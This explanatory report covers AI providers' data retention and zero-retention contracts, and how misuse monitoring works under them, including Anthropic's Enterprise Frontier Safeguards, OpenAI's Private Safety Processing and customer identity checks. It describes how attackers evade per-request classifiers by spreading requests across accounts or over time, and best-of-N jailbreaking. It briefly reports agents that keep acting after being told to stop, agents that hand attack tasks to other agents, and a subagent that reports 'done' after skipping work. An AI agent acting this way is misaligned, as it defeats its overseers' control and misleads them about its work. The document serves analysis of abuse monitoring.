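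The third set, for "Google Frontier Models", currently applies to a single model for cybersecurity work. Google may log the model's prompts and responses for up to 30 days inside the customer's own cloud environment. For Master Agreement customers, Google considers these logs to meet ZDR standards because its staff have no right to read them. This is quite a loose use of the term, and it would not meet Anthropic's definition, because the text can exist for a month and Google's software analyses it.

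At Google, ZDR also ordinarily depends more on the customer's settings than on a contract. According to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, a customer must avoid or switch off each feature that stores data. When a model uses Google Search, Google keeps the derived queries for up to three days. When it uses Google Maps, Google keeps prompts and output for 30 days. The Deep Research agent stores session data for seven days. Customers can't turn off storage for any of these three features. The Interactions API saves conversations by default, so a customer whose programmer forgets to turn this off doesn't have zero retention.

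When Microsoft's software finds signs of abuse on Azure, the company may select some of the customer's prompts and responses for review. AI models usually do this review and store no text, but Microsoft keeps text for human reviewers in a separate store. Customers approved for "modified abuse monitoring" are exempt from that storage and from human review, though automated review can continue as each request comes in. Microsoft offers this only to customers who have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme. Its main data page doesn't give a time limit for the separate store, but Singh (2025), a Microsoft moderator, said in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* that text is kept there for up to 30 days.

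Providers in mainland China can't offer zero data retention because the law requires them to keep network logs for at least six months, according to a lawyer writing in Huxiu's *Anthropic发布Mythos级模型后微软限制员工使用，零数据留存协议被废除引发行业讨论* (2026).

### Whether a customer can check

Azure customers can look up a value called "ContentLogging", which is "false" when Microsoft has turned off storage for abuse monitoring. This shows how Microsoft has configured the account, but it doesn't confirm what is stored on the disks.

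*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes how the security company Dragos tested providers from outside. Over several months, its researchers sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web address and a fake set of AWS login keys tied to an empty account. Nobody should use such keys, so a login attempt meant that someone had obtained the prompt, and the keys identified which prompt it was.

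According to Dragos, at least three providers had suffered breaches. In November 2026, OpenRouter removed three providers from its service and withdrew zero data retention eligibility from 125 endpoints. It found no breach of its own systems.

The method can expose a provider that leaks text, but a company that secretly stored every prompt on a secure server and never tried the keys would pass. The findings therefore give a minimum for how often providers break their promises, and they provide little evidence about the large developers' own ZDR contracts.

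### What a provider can catch without keeping the text

Under ordinary ZDR, OpenAI's safety systems judge each interaction separately, but they still catch a lot of misuse. A classifier can detect a plainly worded request for working ransomware as easily under ZDR as under any other contract, and the provider can refuse the request before discarding the text. For images, OpenAI uses a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, and blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation.

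A single request can also contain earlier messages, because a chat app usually resends the conversation with each new message. If a user moves over twenty messages from networking homework to breaking into a hospital, the twentieth request may include all the others, and the classifier can judge them together. It cannot do this when the user starts a new conversation for each step or spreads the steps over several accounts. Microsoft also warns that detection "may be less accurate" without human review.

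After deletion, the provider may have only a flag. Suppose one software company's requests trigger 40 cyberattack flags in one night. An analyst can see the account, time and model, and can check whether this has happened there before. But the flags might come from a break-in, a security team testing its own product, or an agent that reread the same suspicious file 40 times. The analyst can't tell which, and can't run a better classifier on the deleted requests later.

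Flags are also hard to interpret in bulk, because most of them can be false alarms. Suppose 100 out of 10 million requests are harmful. A classifier that catches 90 of those but wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless requests would also produce about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

If the analyst knew the classifier's error rates exactly, the true number could still be recovered. Let N be the number of requests, F the number of flags, s the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches and f the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. The number of harmful requests H is then

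H = (F − fN) / (s − f)

With f at 0.1%, the formula gives the right answer of about 100. But if the analyst puts f at 0.09%, it gives about 1,200, and at 0.11% it gives a negative number. The analyst would have to know the classifier's error rate on ZDR traffic to within a tiny fraction of a percentage point, and a provider that measured the rate on other customers' traffic cannot confirm that it applies to ZDR traffic. If the text were available, a reviewer who read 1,000 randomly chosen flagged requests would find about nine real cases, which is enough for a rough estimate.

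Under ZDR, the customer may be the only party able to find out what a flag meant. OpenAI makes customers with ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies, and for any moderation and reporting that the law requires. AWS holds Bedrock customers responsible for what their end users submit. If it detects a possible violation, it may email the customer for an explanation, and it can suspend customers who don't reply. Giving customers this duty is sensible because they know their users, but it doesn't ensure that they have kept any logs.

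### How much traffic ZDR covers

None of these five companies publishes how many customers have ZDR or what share of its traffic those customers send. OpenAI and Anthropic approve customers individually, Microsoft restricts its version mainly to customers with an account team, and Google's exemption depends on the type of contract. These eligibility rules favour large organisations, so ZDR's share of traffic is probably larger than its share of customers, perhaps by a wide margin. If 2% of customers had ZDR and each sent 100 times as much traffic as each of the others, they would account for about two thirds of all traffic.

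That figure is an illustration, and the real one could be a few per cent. The providers could calculate it without reading any prompts, because they bill these customers by the token.

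## Misuse spread over many requests, and the dispute over keeping logs

If a provider deletes each request once it has answered, its safety systems can only judge requests one at a time. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both decided this was no longer enough for their strongest models. They wanted cross-request detection, which finds misuse by analysing many requests together, over time or across accounts. Anthropic at first insisted on keeping customers' text to do this, and many customers objected.

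The argument for keeping logs has three premises:

1. People can split serious misuse into requests that each look harmless.
2. Only the linked requests reveal the misuse.
3. Linking requests requires storing them.

The first premise is probably true and the second is somewhat overstated. The third is true only in a form too weak to support the argument.

### Splitting a harmful task into harmless parts

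Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Network administrators ask both questions for legitimate reasons, so a classifier that checks only one of them has little basis for identifying misuse.

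Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. This example supports the premise less well because each version asks for something harmful. A classifier may therefore catch most of them, and the provider could count the failed attempts without keeping any text. The company's other examples, espionage and data extortion, support it better because much of the work involved, such as listing the machines on a network or sorting files, looks like ordinary administration.

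Agents can also split up a task without anyone meaning to hide it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen login details from one session to the next. Each agent may have handled only a fragment of the attack. OpenAI also describes a failure with no bad intent, in which an agent keeps acting after the user has told it to stop. The order to stop and the later actions can be in different requests, and neither looks wrong alone.

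Outsiders largely have to rely on what the companies say about how common this is, because only the companies have seen the traffic, and neither announcement gives a figure. But Anthropic had a commercial reason not to exaggerate. In an August risk report that Axios quotes, it predicted that its retention rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow.

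### Adding up weak signals

Suppose a provider starts from the guess that one user in about 100,000 is planning something seriously harmful, so the prior odds are 1 to 100,000. Suppose also that each suspicious request is 1.5 times as likely to come from such a user as from anyone else. If the signals are independent, each one multiplies the odds by 1.5, and after n of them

odds of misuse = 1.5ⁿ / 100,000

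The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

| Linked suspicious requests | Odds of misuse | Probability of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000015 | 0.0015% |
| 10 | 0.00058 | 0.06% |
| 20 | 0.033 | 3% |
| 30 | 1.9 | 66% |
| 40 | 111 | 99% |

Twenty linked requests would justify a closer look, and thirty make misuse more likely than not. If the system assesses the same thirty requests separately, the odds of misuse are only about 1 to 67,000 for each one. Raising an alarm at that level would produce tens of thousands of false alarms for each real case, so in practice the provider has to let all thirty requests through.

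An attacker can exploit this by spreading requests across accounts or over time. With ten requests on each of three accounts, no account's probability gets above 0.06% unless the provider works out that the accounts belong together. Sending one suspicious request every two days instead of every day leaves fifteen in a 30-day log instead of thirty, which lowers the probability to 0.4%.

The table assumes that the signals are independent, but real signals often aren't. A network engineer investigating a break-in might send thirty suspicious requests in a week, all for the same job. If these are six batches of five near-copies, and each batch counts as one signal, the probability of misuse is about 0.01%. If all thirty count as one signal, it is 0.0015%, the same as for a single request. A system that assumed independence would calculate 66% in either case and flag the engineer for misuse.

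Dependence between requests can also help the defender. If two requests each multiply the odds that a user is an attacker by 1.5, and they are independent, together they multiply the odds by 2.25. But a question about a weakness followed by a question about avoiding detection might be 50 times as common among attackers as among other people. The system can detect this pattern only by analyzing the two requests together.

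The system also has to count unsuspicious requests. A factor of 1.5 could arise if 30% of an attacker's requests look suspicious and 20% of everyone else's do. An ordinary user who sends 150 requests will then send about 30 suspicious ones, so a system that counted only those would eventually flag every heavy user. Each unsuspicious request is slight evidence of innocence and multiplies the odds that the user is an attacker by 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. For a real attacker, those odds then rise much more slowly, and it takes about 410 requests of both kinds for them to reach 1 to 1. The system therefore needs a long and fairly complete record of what each user did.

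### What the provider has to remember

The second premise, that only linked requests can reveal this kind of misuse, is too strong. A late request in an agent session may include most of the session's history, so a classifier can sometimes find the pattern in that request alone. The victim of an attack may also notice it. A bank can search its own logs for an employee's earlier requests, although it probably knows less than the model's developer about how people misuse models elsewhere.

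The third premise matters more to the dispute. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, points out that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it keeps some information over time. But it may not need to keep much. In the calculation above, the provider needs only one number per account, which it can multiply by 1.5 or 0.875 after each request before discarding the text. Even under ordinary ZDR contracts, Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results, so it already has most of what it would need for a simple running score.

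A running score, however, can't show whether the twelfth suspicious request merely repeated the eleventh, or whether two accounts are working on the same piece of code. Without the text of the requests, nobody can check whether a flag was a false alarm or search old requests for a newly discovered kind of attack.

Stored text therefore helps most when the signals aren't independent or the original classifier was wrong, which probably covers most difficult cases. This is a good reason to keep the text for a while, but the customer could store it instead of the provider and let the provider's software analyse it there. Both companies now offer this arrangement, called customer-held monitoring.

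### The dispute in 2026

Anthropic was considering the problem months before its customers heard about it. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, mentions an internal report on data retention that went to the company's leadership on 29 March. On 5 May the company decided not to set a further public goal on the subject because it had already started a major project to change retention for certain future models.

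The resulting 30-day rule for Covered Models took effect on 9 June and applied at first to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic reserves the label for models that are a substantial step up in capability and create elevated risk if misused. Consumers noticed no difference, because the company already stored their chats. The rule affected organisations with ZDR, including those that reached Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. They could accept retention in one workspace and keep ZDR in the others. Anthropic also promised to record every time a reviewer opened a conversation, in a log that reviewers can't alter.

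Many organisations, especially in regulated industries, still found the rule hard to accept. As Anthropic later described their objections, a company that lets another supplier store its data may have to notify all its customers and change its contracts. Some organisations also have rules about who may read privileged legal material or drug safety reports, and Anthropic's reviewers aren't cleared to read them, however carefully Anthropic records what its reviewers do.

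OpenAI offered an alternative on 19 August, when it previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP). Without naming Anthropic, its post complained that some recent deployments had required customers to let their provider retain sensitive content. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, the *Wall Street Journal* saw the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers, and the early testers included Microsoft and Databricks. Gogia said the disagreement was about who holds the evidence. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the evidence and the provider to hold only the alert.

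On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which stores the text in the customer's own cloud account rather than with Anthropic. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) described the company as backing away from its retention requirement. The Stack was closer to what happened, pointing out that customers must still store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor.

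Anthropic also made a surprising concession by letting eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 under ZDR until EFS was ready. Only weeks earlier, in the risk report, it had called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Yet it was willing to do without retention for some of its largest customers for almost three months. Perhaps it considered these customers unlikely to misuse the models, or feared losing them to OpenAI.

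By November, OpenAI's documentation listed ZDR with PSP as available to approved customers. EFS entered public beta later that month (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, 24 November; Pogorelec, 25 November). Customers could get it directly from Anthropic or through Amazon and Google, and it was due to come to Microsoft Foundry. The 30-day rule still generally applies to organisations that don't use EFS, and it now covers six models, including Claude Fable 5.2.

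### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

Suppose a thief steals the API key of the insurance company from the earlier example and uses it at night to plan a break-in at another firm. If the insurer has ZDR with PSP, the process works roughly like this:

1. The insurer has already set up storage that it controls, which OpenAI requires for this arrangement.
2. OpenAI's existing safety systems check each request individually. The thief's questions look harmless and pass.
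3. The prompts and responses stay in the insurer's storage, and OpenAI keeps no copy of its own, apart from suspect images, as under ordinary ZDR.
4. OpenAI's automated systems analyse related requests together and find a pattern that suggests an attack.
5. The insurer receives the full alert. OpenAI's staff learn only its category and severity.
6. OpenAI decides whether to take action against the account. The insurer can investigate in its own logs, and may share some of the text with OpenAI if it wants to appeal or help.

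The sixth step is difficult because OpenAI's staff can't tell from the alert whether it concerns a thief or the insurer's own security tests. Suspending the account may take away the claims clerks' tool for no good reason, but a thief could continue while OpenAI waits for an explanation.

The appeal process mainly helps honest customers. A dishonest customer could leave out the worst text or edit it. A provider can detect edits by keeping a cryptographic fingerprint of each request, a short code calculated from the text. The code doesn't reveal the text, but changing even one word of the text produces a different code. The fingerprint wouldn't help if the customer claimed to have lost the file.

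Private Retention, under which OpenAI stores the text itself, now also uses PSP (its former name was "Eyes Off"). In the August preview, only the customer would hold the keys to this text, but the current rules still allow human review where the law requires it. To carry out such a review without the customer's help, OpenAI would need a way to decrypt the text. Customers who care about this should probably ask who holds the keys rather than rely on the arrangement's name.

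Private Retention may also keep less than a full record. For its Responses and Decisions APIs, OpenAI says it may retain flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review. Requests that look harmless individually would be kept only if they were in the sample. If OpenAI kept one request in five at random, about six of the thief's thirty suspicious requests would remain, and the probability of misuse would fall from 66% to about 0.01%. A sample that kept whole sessions or whole accounts would work much better for the sessions or accounts it included.

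Customers also have to trust that the software does only what OpenAI says it does. Gogia thinks the design is entirely feasible and that verification is the hard part. One possible solution is to combine confidential computing, in which special hardware shields data while a program works on it, with remote attestation, which lets an outsider check which program is running. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team working on this, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such methods give stronger guarantees than a written policy, but also lists remaining problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are difficult because a provider has to keep changing its detector as attackers change their methods, and customers would have to check each new version.

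### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

A customer can turn on the three parts of EFS separately: storage in its own cloud account, encryption with its own keys, and fully automated review. A company that "uses EFS" might therefore have only some of these protections. The steps below assume the insurer has turned on all three.

As under ZDR, Anthropic's safeguards first screen each request individually. The prompts and outputs then go to the insurer's cloud storage, under the name "Sealed Safety Data". After the transfer, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy, according to Pogorelec. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by breaking into a database. The insurer normally sends insurance claims during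 office hours, so questions from its key about another firm's network at 3 a.m. would stand out.

When the system finds something, it creates an alert record with no prompts or responses, which Anthropic calls a "Safety Case". In safety engineering, the term means a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The insurer's security team can fetch the record from storage or through an API and feed it into the software that collects its other security alarms. The team then looks up the underlying conversations itself. Munish Kumar Sharma, head of information security at Wells Fargo, described the division of labour in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

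Anthropic turns off some features under EFS. Customers can't submit new jobs to its service for large batches of requests or run its hosted agents. EFS also doesn't cover features such as file storage, and neither does ordinary ZDR. Anthropic states no exemption for EFS from its general right to keep flagged text for up to two years. That right is hard to reconcile with its promise to keep no copy, unless the company means the right to apply only to the older form of ZDR.

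One objection is that the customer may be the offender. The insurer wants to catch a thief with a stolen key as much as Anthropic does, and the same is true of most dishonest employees. But if the insurer's management were behind the attack, the Safety Case would warn the people it ought to expose, and they might delete the evidence, since they would also control the storage. OpenAI's design has an advantage here because OpenAI learns the category and severity of every alert and can act on them whatever the customer wants. Anthropic's announcement stresses that flags go directly to the customer, but doesn't explain what happens if the customer ignores them.

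How much this matters depends on who is eligible. Anthropic developed EFS with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Such firms have security departments and a lot to lose. If the scheme opens to unvetted small companies, an attacker could set one up to qualify, and the objection would become much stronger.

The customer also takes on the cost of false alarms. Among alerts that just reach the threshold, about one in three will be false if the threshold is a 66% probability of misuse. At a 3% threshold, there would be about thirty false alarms for each real case. When Anthropic's own reviewers checked the flags, the company had a direct financial reason to avoid a low threshold. Under EFS, a missed attack hurts Anthropic's reputation, but the customer pays the people who sort through the alerts and pays its cloud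 company for storing and reading the data.

Anthropic may not find out which alarms were false either. The customer's reviewers know, but they don't have to report it, and Pogorelec says Anthropic won't use the stored data to train its classifiers. Without their reports, the company can't easily measure how often its detector is wrong on EFS traffic. In the roadmap, Anthropic aims to have a system by January 2027 that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products. It might clear some false alarms before they reach the customer, but someone would still have to check its conclusions against real cases.

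### Where the text and the alerts end up

The table compares the four arrangements for ordinary text. The EFS entries are for a customer who has turned on all three parts, and the entries for the 30-day rule are for a customer who uses Anthropic's API directly.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | EFS | ZDR with PSP | Private Retention with PSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | Anthropic's servers | Customer's cloud account | Storage the customer controls | OpenAI's servers |
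| Who holds the keys | Anthropic, unless an eligible customer adds its own | Customer | Customer | Customer, in the August preview; current rules say only that logs are encrypted |
| Who gets the alert | Anthropic | Customer | Customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | The same, in the August preview |
| Can the provider's staff read the text? | Approved reviewers can, by a controlled route | No, with the doubt about flagged content | No, unless the customer shares it | Only if the law requires it |

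Storing each customer's text separately may also make some attacks harder to find. If a thief steals keys from three insurers and sends ten suspicious requests with each, the evidence is in three places. Anthropic originally wanted to retain data so that it could compare activity across accounts, but in their announcements neither company explains whether its software will compare one customer's traffic with another's. On Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company runs the EFS safeguards itself and the data never leave its environment. An attacker who used both Bedrock and Anthropic's own API would face two separate monitoring systems.

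Outside researchers currently gain nothing from any of these arrangements. Under ordinary ZDR, the provider does not keep the text after answering. Under EFS or PSP, the text can be kept long enough to study, but the customer controls access to it, and the provider's software scans it only for misuse and dangerous behaviour by agents. Even the number of alerts per million requests would be useful to outsiders, but neither company has promised in its announcement to publish it.

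## Cloud platforms, resellers and apps: users the developer cannot identify

To combine weak signals about a person, a provider needs to know which requests came from that person. Often it knows only which account to bill, and that account belongs to a company that serves thousands of people. A provider can have a bank's contract and registration number without knowing whether a particular prompt came from an employee, a script or someone using stolen credentials, or which employee it was. It can also notice that forty accounts behave like one person without knowing that person's name.

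### Who bills, who runs the model and who checks for abuse

The same model can reach a deployer by several routes, and the developer's role changes with the route.

| Route | Who bills the deployer | Who runs the model and checks for abuse | What text reaches the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, bought directly | Anthropic | Anthropic | All of it |
| Claude through Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | None |
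| Claude through Google Cloud | Google | Google | Whatever the customer agrees to share |
| Claude through Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | Anthropic | All of it |
| OpenAI models through Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft | None |
| Any model through OpenRouter | OpenRouter | The provider that OpenRouter picks for the request | Depends on that provider |

Microsoft's catalogue offers Claude and OpenAI's models under different arrangements. For Claude, Microsoft bills the customer, but Anthropic runs the model and reviews the content that its safety systems flag, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. For OpenAI's models, Microsoft does all of this itself, and OpenAI receives no prompts or outputs. InfoQ (2026) quotes an engineer, Gregor Beuster, who expects Anthropic's role as operator to "ruffle some feathers in German enterprise" and finds it much easier to get approval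 for OpenAI's models on Azure.

On Bedrock, Anthropic can know who a customer is without seeing any of its text, because AWS leaves it to Anthropic to decide which customers may have zero data retention (ZDR) on Claude models. Google enforces Anthropic's terms on Claude customers through its own monitoring, and in August 2026 it also required customers of Claude Fable 5 to share their prompts and responses with Anthropic.

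None of these companies polices individual users very closely. When Microsoft keeps text for human review, it files the text under the customer's Azure resource, which identifies the customer but not the customer's users. AWS sends its emails about suspected abuse to the account holder, who has to find the person responsible.

A routing service adds another company to the chain. OpenRouter lets an app attach an identifier for each of its users. Where a provider requires a user identity, OpenRouter uses that identifier to create a scrambled one, which it sends to the provider. If the app sends no identifier, all its users share one identity, so a provider that blocks one of them can block the whole account.

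### A counselling app with one account and 8,000 users

Suppose a small company runs a counselling app with 8,000 users on OpenAI's API. OpenAI has one customer's billing address and a stream of requests. If the app company keeps records, it knows its users' email addresses and which conversations belong to whom.

Suppose that in one week, 400 conversations in an app with 8,000 users mention suicidal thoughts. They could come from 400 people (5% of users) having one such conversation each, or from 40 people (0.5%) having ten each. OpenAI's records would fit both cases, so even with the full text, its estimate of how many people are in danger could be wrong by a factor of ten. It also could not easily tell whether someone who was desperate on Monday felt better on Thursday. People in distress often mention their names, jobs and towns, so the text may identify individuals, but such details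 are a poor basis for counting them.

The shared account also makes misuse detection less reliable. In the earlier calculation, thirty suspicious requests made misuse likely only if one person had sent them all. An account with 8,000 users will eventually produce thirty even if nobody is planning misuse, and a system that treats the account as one person will raise a false alarm.

One user who keeps asking about dangerous chemistry could cause the counselling service's 7,999 other users to lose access. Under OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach the high-risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If they continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model.

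### Hashed identifiers

OpenAI's remedy is the safety identifier, a string that the app sends with each request to show which user the request is for. OpenAI advises apps to make the string by hashing the user's name or email address. Hashing always turns the same address into the same string, but the calculation can't simply be run backwards to recover the address.

With identifiers, OpenAI could find out whether 40 or 400 people had talked about suicide. It could also block one user without affecting the others. For now, it may do this over suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. It cannot unblock an individual identifier, so a user blocked by mistake may lose the service permanently. Blocked users can also easily return by opening new accounts unless the app prevents this, as OpenAI requests.

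Hashing email addresses protects privacy less than it may appear to. Anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for matches, and two apps that hash the same address the same way produce the same string. OpenAI could then, in principle, notice that one person uses both a counselling app and a coding tool. An app can prevent this by mixing its own secret value into the address before hashing it. But if every app does so, the provider can no longer recognise an attacker who spreads work across several apps.

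Identifiers can also fail for more ordinary reasons. An app can send a session ID instead of a user ID for visitors who haven't logged in, so someone who visits five times may count as five people. An app with both text and voice has to send the identifier separately for each, because OpenAI doesn't carry it over from one to the other.

Anthropic's *User Profiles* describes a fuller record, which registers each end customer so that a request can identify the person or company it is for. A profile can include a country, a hashed email address, the date the person joined and whether their account is active. It also distinguishes individuals who use the platform's own product from companies that the platform resells Claude to. This distinction is useful because a reseller's customer may have thousands of users of its own.

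According to Anthropic's *List User Profiles*, the platform supplies all these details and Anthropic doesn't verify them. Fields can be left empty. OpenAI recommends sending user identifiers but doesn't require it, so the apps that send them are probably more careful than average. A study of only those apps would probably underestimate misuse.

### Checking who the customer is

Know-your-customer rules, a term from banking, require a business to check its customers' identities. AI companies set such conditions themselves for some models and features. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI as moving from limiting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities.

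OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* may require an organisation to provide its legal name, address and tax or registration number, which OpenAI can compare with official records. A person may also have to show a physical government ID and take a selfie, and can verify only one account or organisation. That makes it harder to open verified accounts in bulk. But the counselling company would pass the check without telling OpenAI anything about its 8,000 users.

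The checks also exclude some honest people. OpenAI accepts IDs only from supported countries and won't manually override a failed result, though applicants who fail keep any access they already had. For its cybersecurity programme, OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan and a physical security key before they can start verifying their identity. TechRadar reported that when Anthropic began asking some Claude users for ID in April 2026, through a company called Persona, some worried about what would happen to their data.

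Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets stricter requirements for security professionals who want broader access. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can apply for the tier that allows attack simulations only if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. This route excludes skilled newcomers but might admit an established criminal group with a respectable front company.

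The scheme also lets Anthropic identify some customers who use Claude through other companies' platforms. A company that buys Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft can link its cloud account to an Anthropic account and prove that it controls both. A customer of another company's Claude-powered platform can follow an enrolment link and apply to Anthropic directly, so Anthropic doesn't have to rely on the platform to identify the customer.

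These checks are useless if a verified customer can pass its access on. OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which gives approved security teams fewer refusals, therefore forbids them to resell the access or build it into a product for others. Anthropic's programme covers only internal use by default. A security firm can apply to use Claude on a client's behalf if the client never prompts the model, but Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt it. Where the user's identity matters most, the companies mostly limit intermediaries because they can't reliably identify the users behind them.

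### Real accounts with the wrong users

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that some of the misuse it had seen involved enterprise customers' stolen or misappropriated credentials, but it named no cases and gave no numbers. Identity checks don't prevent this, because the account holder is who it claims to be. A usage study would count the thief's requests as the customer's.

Shorter-lived credentials limit the damage a stolen key can do. Anthropic's cyber programme requires members to replace their API keys at least every seven days, so a thief who copies a key at a random moment can use it for at most three and a half days on average. From 15 December 2026, the programme will stop accepting long-lived keys even in its lowest tier.

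Fraudulent accounts make a few users look like many, the opposite of the problem with the counselling app. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Distillation is common and often legitimate, but Anthropic's terms prohibited this use. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges, including more than 150,000 from DeepSeek, 3.4 million from Moonshot AI and 13 million from MiniMax.

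That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which someone who sends ten messages a day would reach in a little over two months. On volume alone, many of the accounts may have looked ordinary. But volume probably varied widely between accounts. Anthropic attributes "hundreds" of accounts to Moonshot, and if that means fewer than a thousand, they averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each.

The developers bought access from resellers that run large networks of accounts on Anthropic's API and the cloud platforms. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. A single account could carry requests from a laboratory, a hobbyist who wanted cheap access, or both. Anthropic found that a typical prompt looked harmless alone and became suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times.

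Anthropic traced the campaigns mainly through metadata, such as internet addresses, shared payment methods and the timing of requests. In some cases, other companies had observed the same actors. Zero data retention (ZDR) agreements don't cover metadata, so they don't necessarily prevent a provider from finding a coordinated network.

Outsiders largely have to trust Anthropic's attribution, because it didn't publish the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with the three companies and used the post to argue for export controls on chips. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. But according to Just Security, OpenAI separately told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had got round OpenAI's access restrictions to collect model outputs, which makes at least the accusation against DeepSeek more credible.

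A usage study that sampled this traffic would probably have classified most of it as coding and data analysis, because those were the tasks in the prompts. It would also have counted thousands of customers instead of three main ones. It would probably have recorded the wrong country for those three as well, since Anthropic doesn't sell commercial access to Claude in China.

### Countries by billing address

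Even honest customers can appear in the wrong country. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), OpenRouter's study of its own traffic, assigned each account to a region by its billing location. The study considered this more reliable than IP addresses, which are often imprecise or anonymised, but warned that some users share an organisation's account or pay through a third party, and that a large company may pay one bill for staff in several regions.

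Apps cause the same distortion. If the counselling company pays from Dublin and 6,000 of its 8,000 users live in Britain, all 8,000 count as Irish. In general,

billed share = true share − share billed abroad + share of foreign users billed here

where every share is a percentage of the world total. Suppose users in India account for 10% of all tokens, but half of those tokens go through apps with American billing addresses. Suppose also that American users account for 40%, and that no other use crosses a border. India's billed share is then 10 − 5 = 5%, and America's is 40 + 5 = 45%. The same five points halve India's figure and raise America's by only an eighth, so countries that mostly use other countries' apps can look as though they have barely taken up AI.

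Aubakirova and colleagues report that more than half of OpenRouter's usage comes from outside the United States. The true share could be higher or lower, because billing data counts foreigners who use American apps as American usage and Americans who use foreign apps as foreign usage. The country field in Anthropic's user profiles could correct some of this for Claude, but only for apps that fill it in, and not for Claude on Bedrock, where Anthropic never handles the requests.

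## Agents: what the model provider sees of an automated task

A model provider would miss much of what agents do even if it knew who every user was, because most of an agent's work happens on other people's machines. The model only writes text. The deployer's software turns some of that text into actions, then sends the model a report of what happened.

### Inside the loop

Suppose the insurance company sets an agent to remove duplicate claims from its database overnight. One pass through the loop looks like this:

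1. The insurer's software sends the model an instruction, "find claims that staff entered twice and delete the later copy", and a list of tools it can call. The provider receives all of this.
2. The model replies with a tool call that amounts to "delete claim 4471". The provider has this too, since its own machines produced it.
3. The insurer's software decides whether to carry out the call. It might check the agent's permissions or wait for an employee to click "approve". None of this reaches the provider unless the software mentions it later.
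4. The insurer's database deletes the record, out of the provider's sight.
5. The software sends back a result, such as "1 record deleted", usually with the whole history so far. The provider receives whatever the software includes.
6. The model reads the result and either makes another tool call or announces that it has finished.

Suppose claim 4471 wasn't a duplicate. A hailstorm damaged a couple's two cars, and they filed two claims with the same date and address. "1 record deleted" is still true, and the transcript looks like a success. Three weeks later the couple call to ask where the rest of their money is. The insurer can trace the mistake if it kept its logs, but the provider probably never hears about it.

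The model has no more information than the provider. Its only record of the database is what the software sent back, so asking it afterwards whether the job went well adds very little.

Providers run some tools themselves, such as web search and code execution, and when they do, they can also record step 4. But if an agent fills in a form on someone else's website, the provider knows only what the agent submitted and what page came back, not what the website's owner did with the form.

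### Jobs that are harder to follow

The overnight job is a simple case, with one model and one list of actions. Many deployers build something messier.

The insurer might use one company's model to plan the work, a cheaper one from a second company to read scanned claim forms, and an open-weight model on its own server to write letters. If the second model misreads a date, the planning model bases an otherwise sensible decision on the wrong date. The first provider's records then show no error. The second provider has a record of the misread date but not of what it led to, and neither company has the letter that went out.

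Agents can also direct other agents. A lead agent could divide the claims into 20 batches, give each to a subagent and get back one paragraph from each. If every agent uses the same provider, that provider processes all the text, but it may be unable to link the 21 separate conversations. If a subagent skips half its batch and reports "done", the lead agent's conversation won't show the failure.

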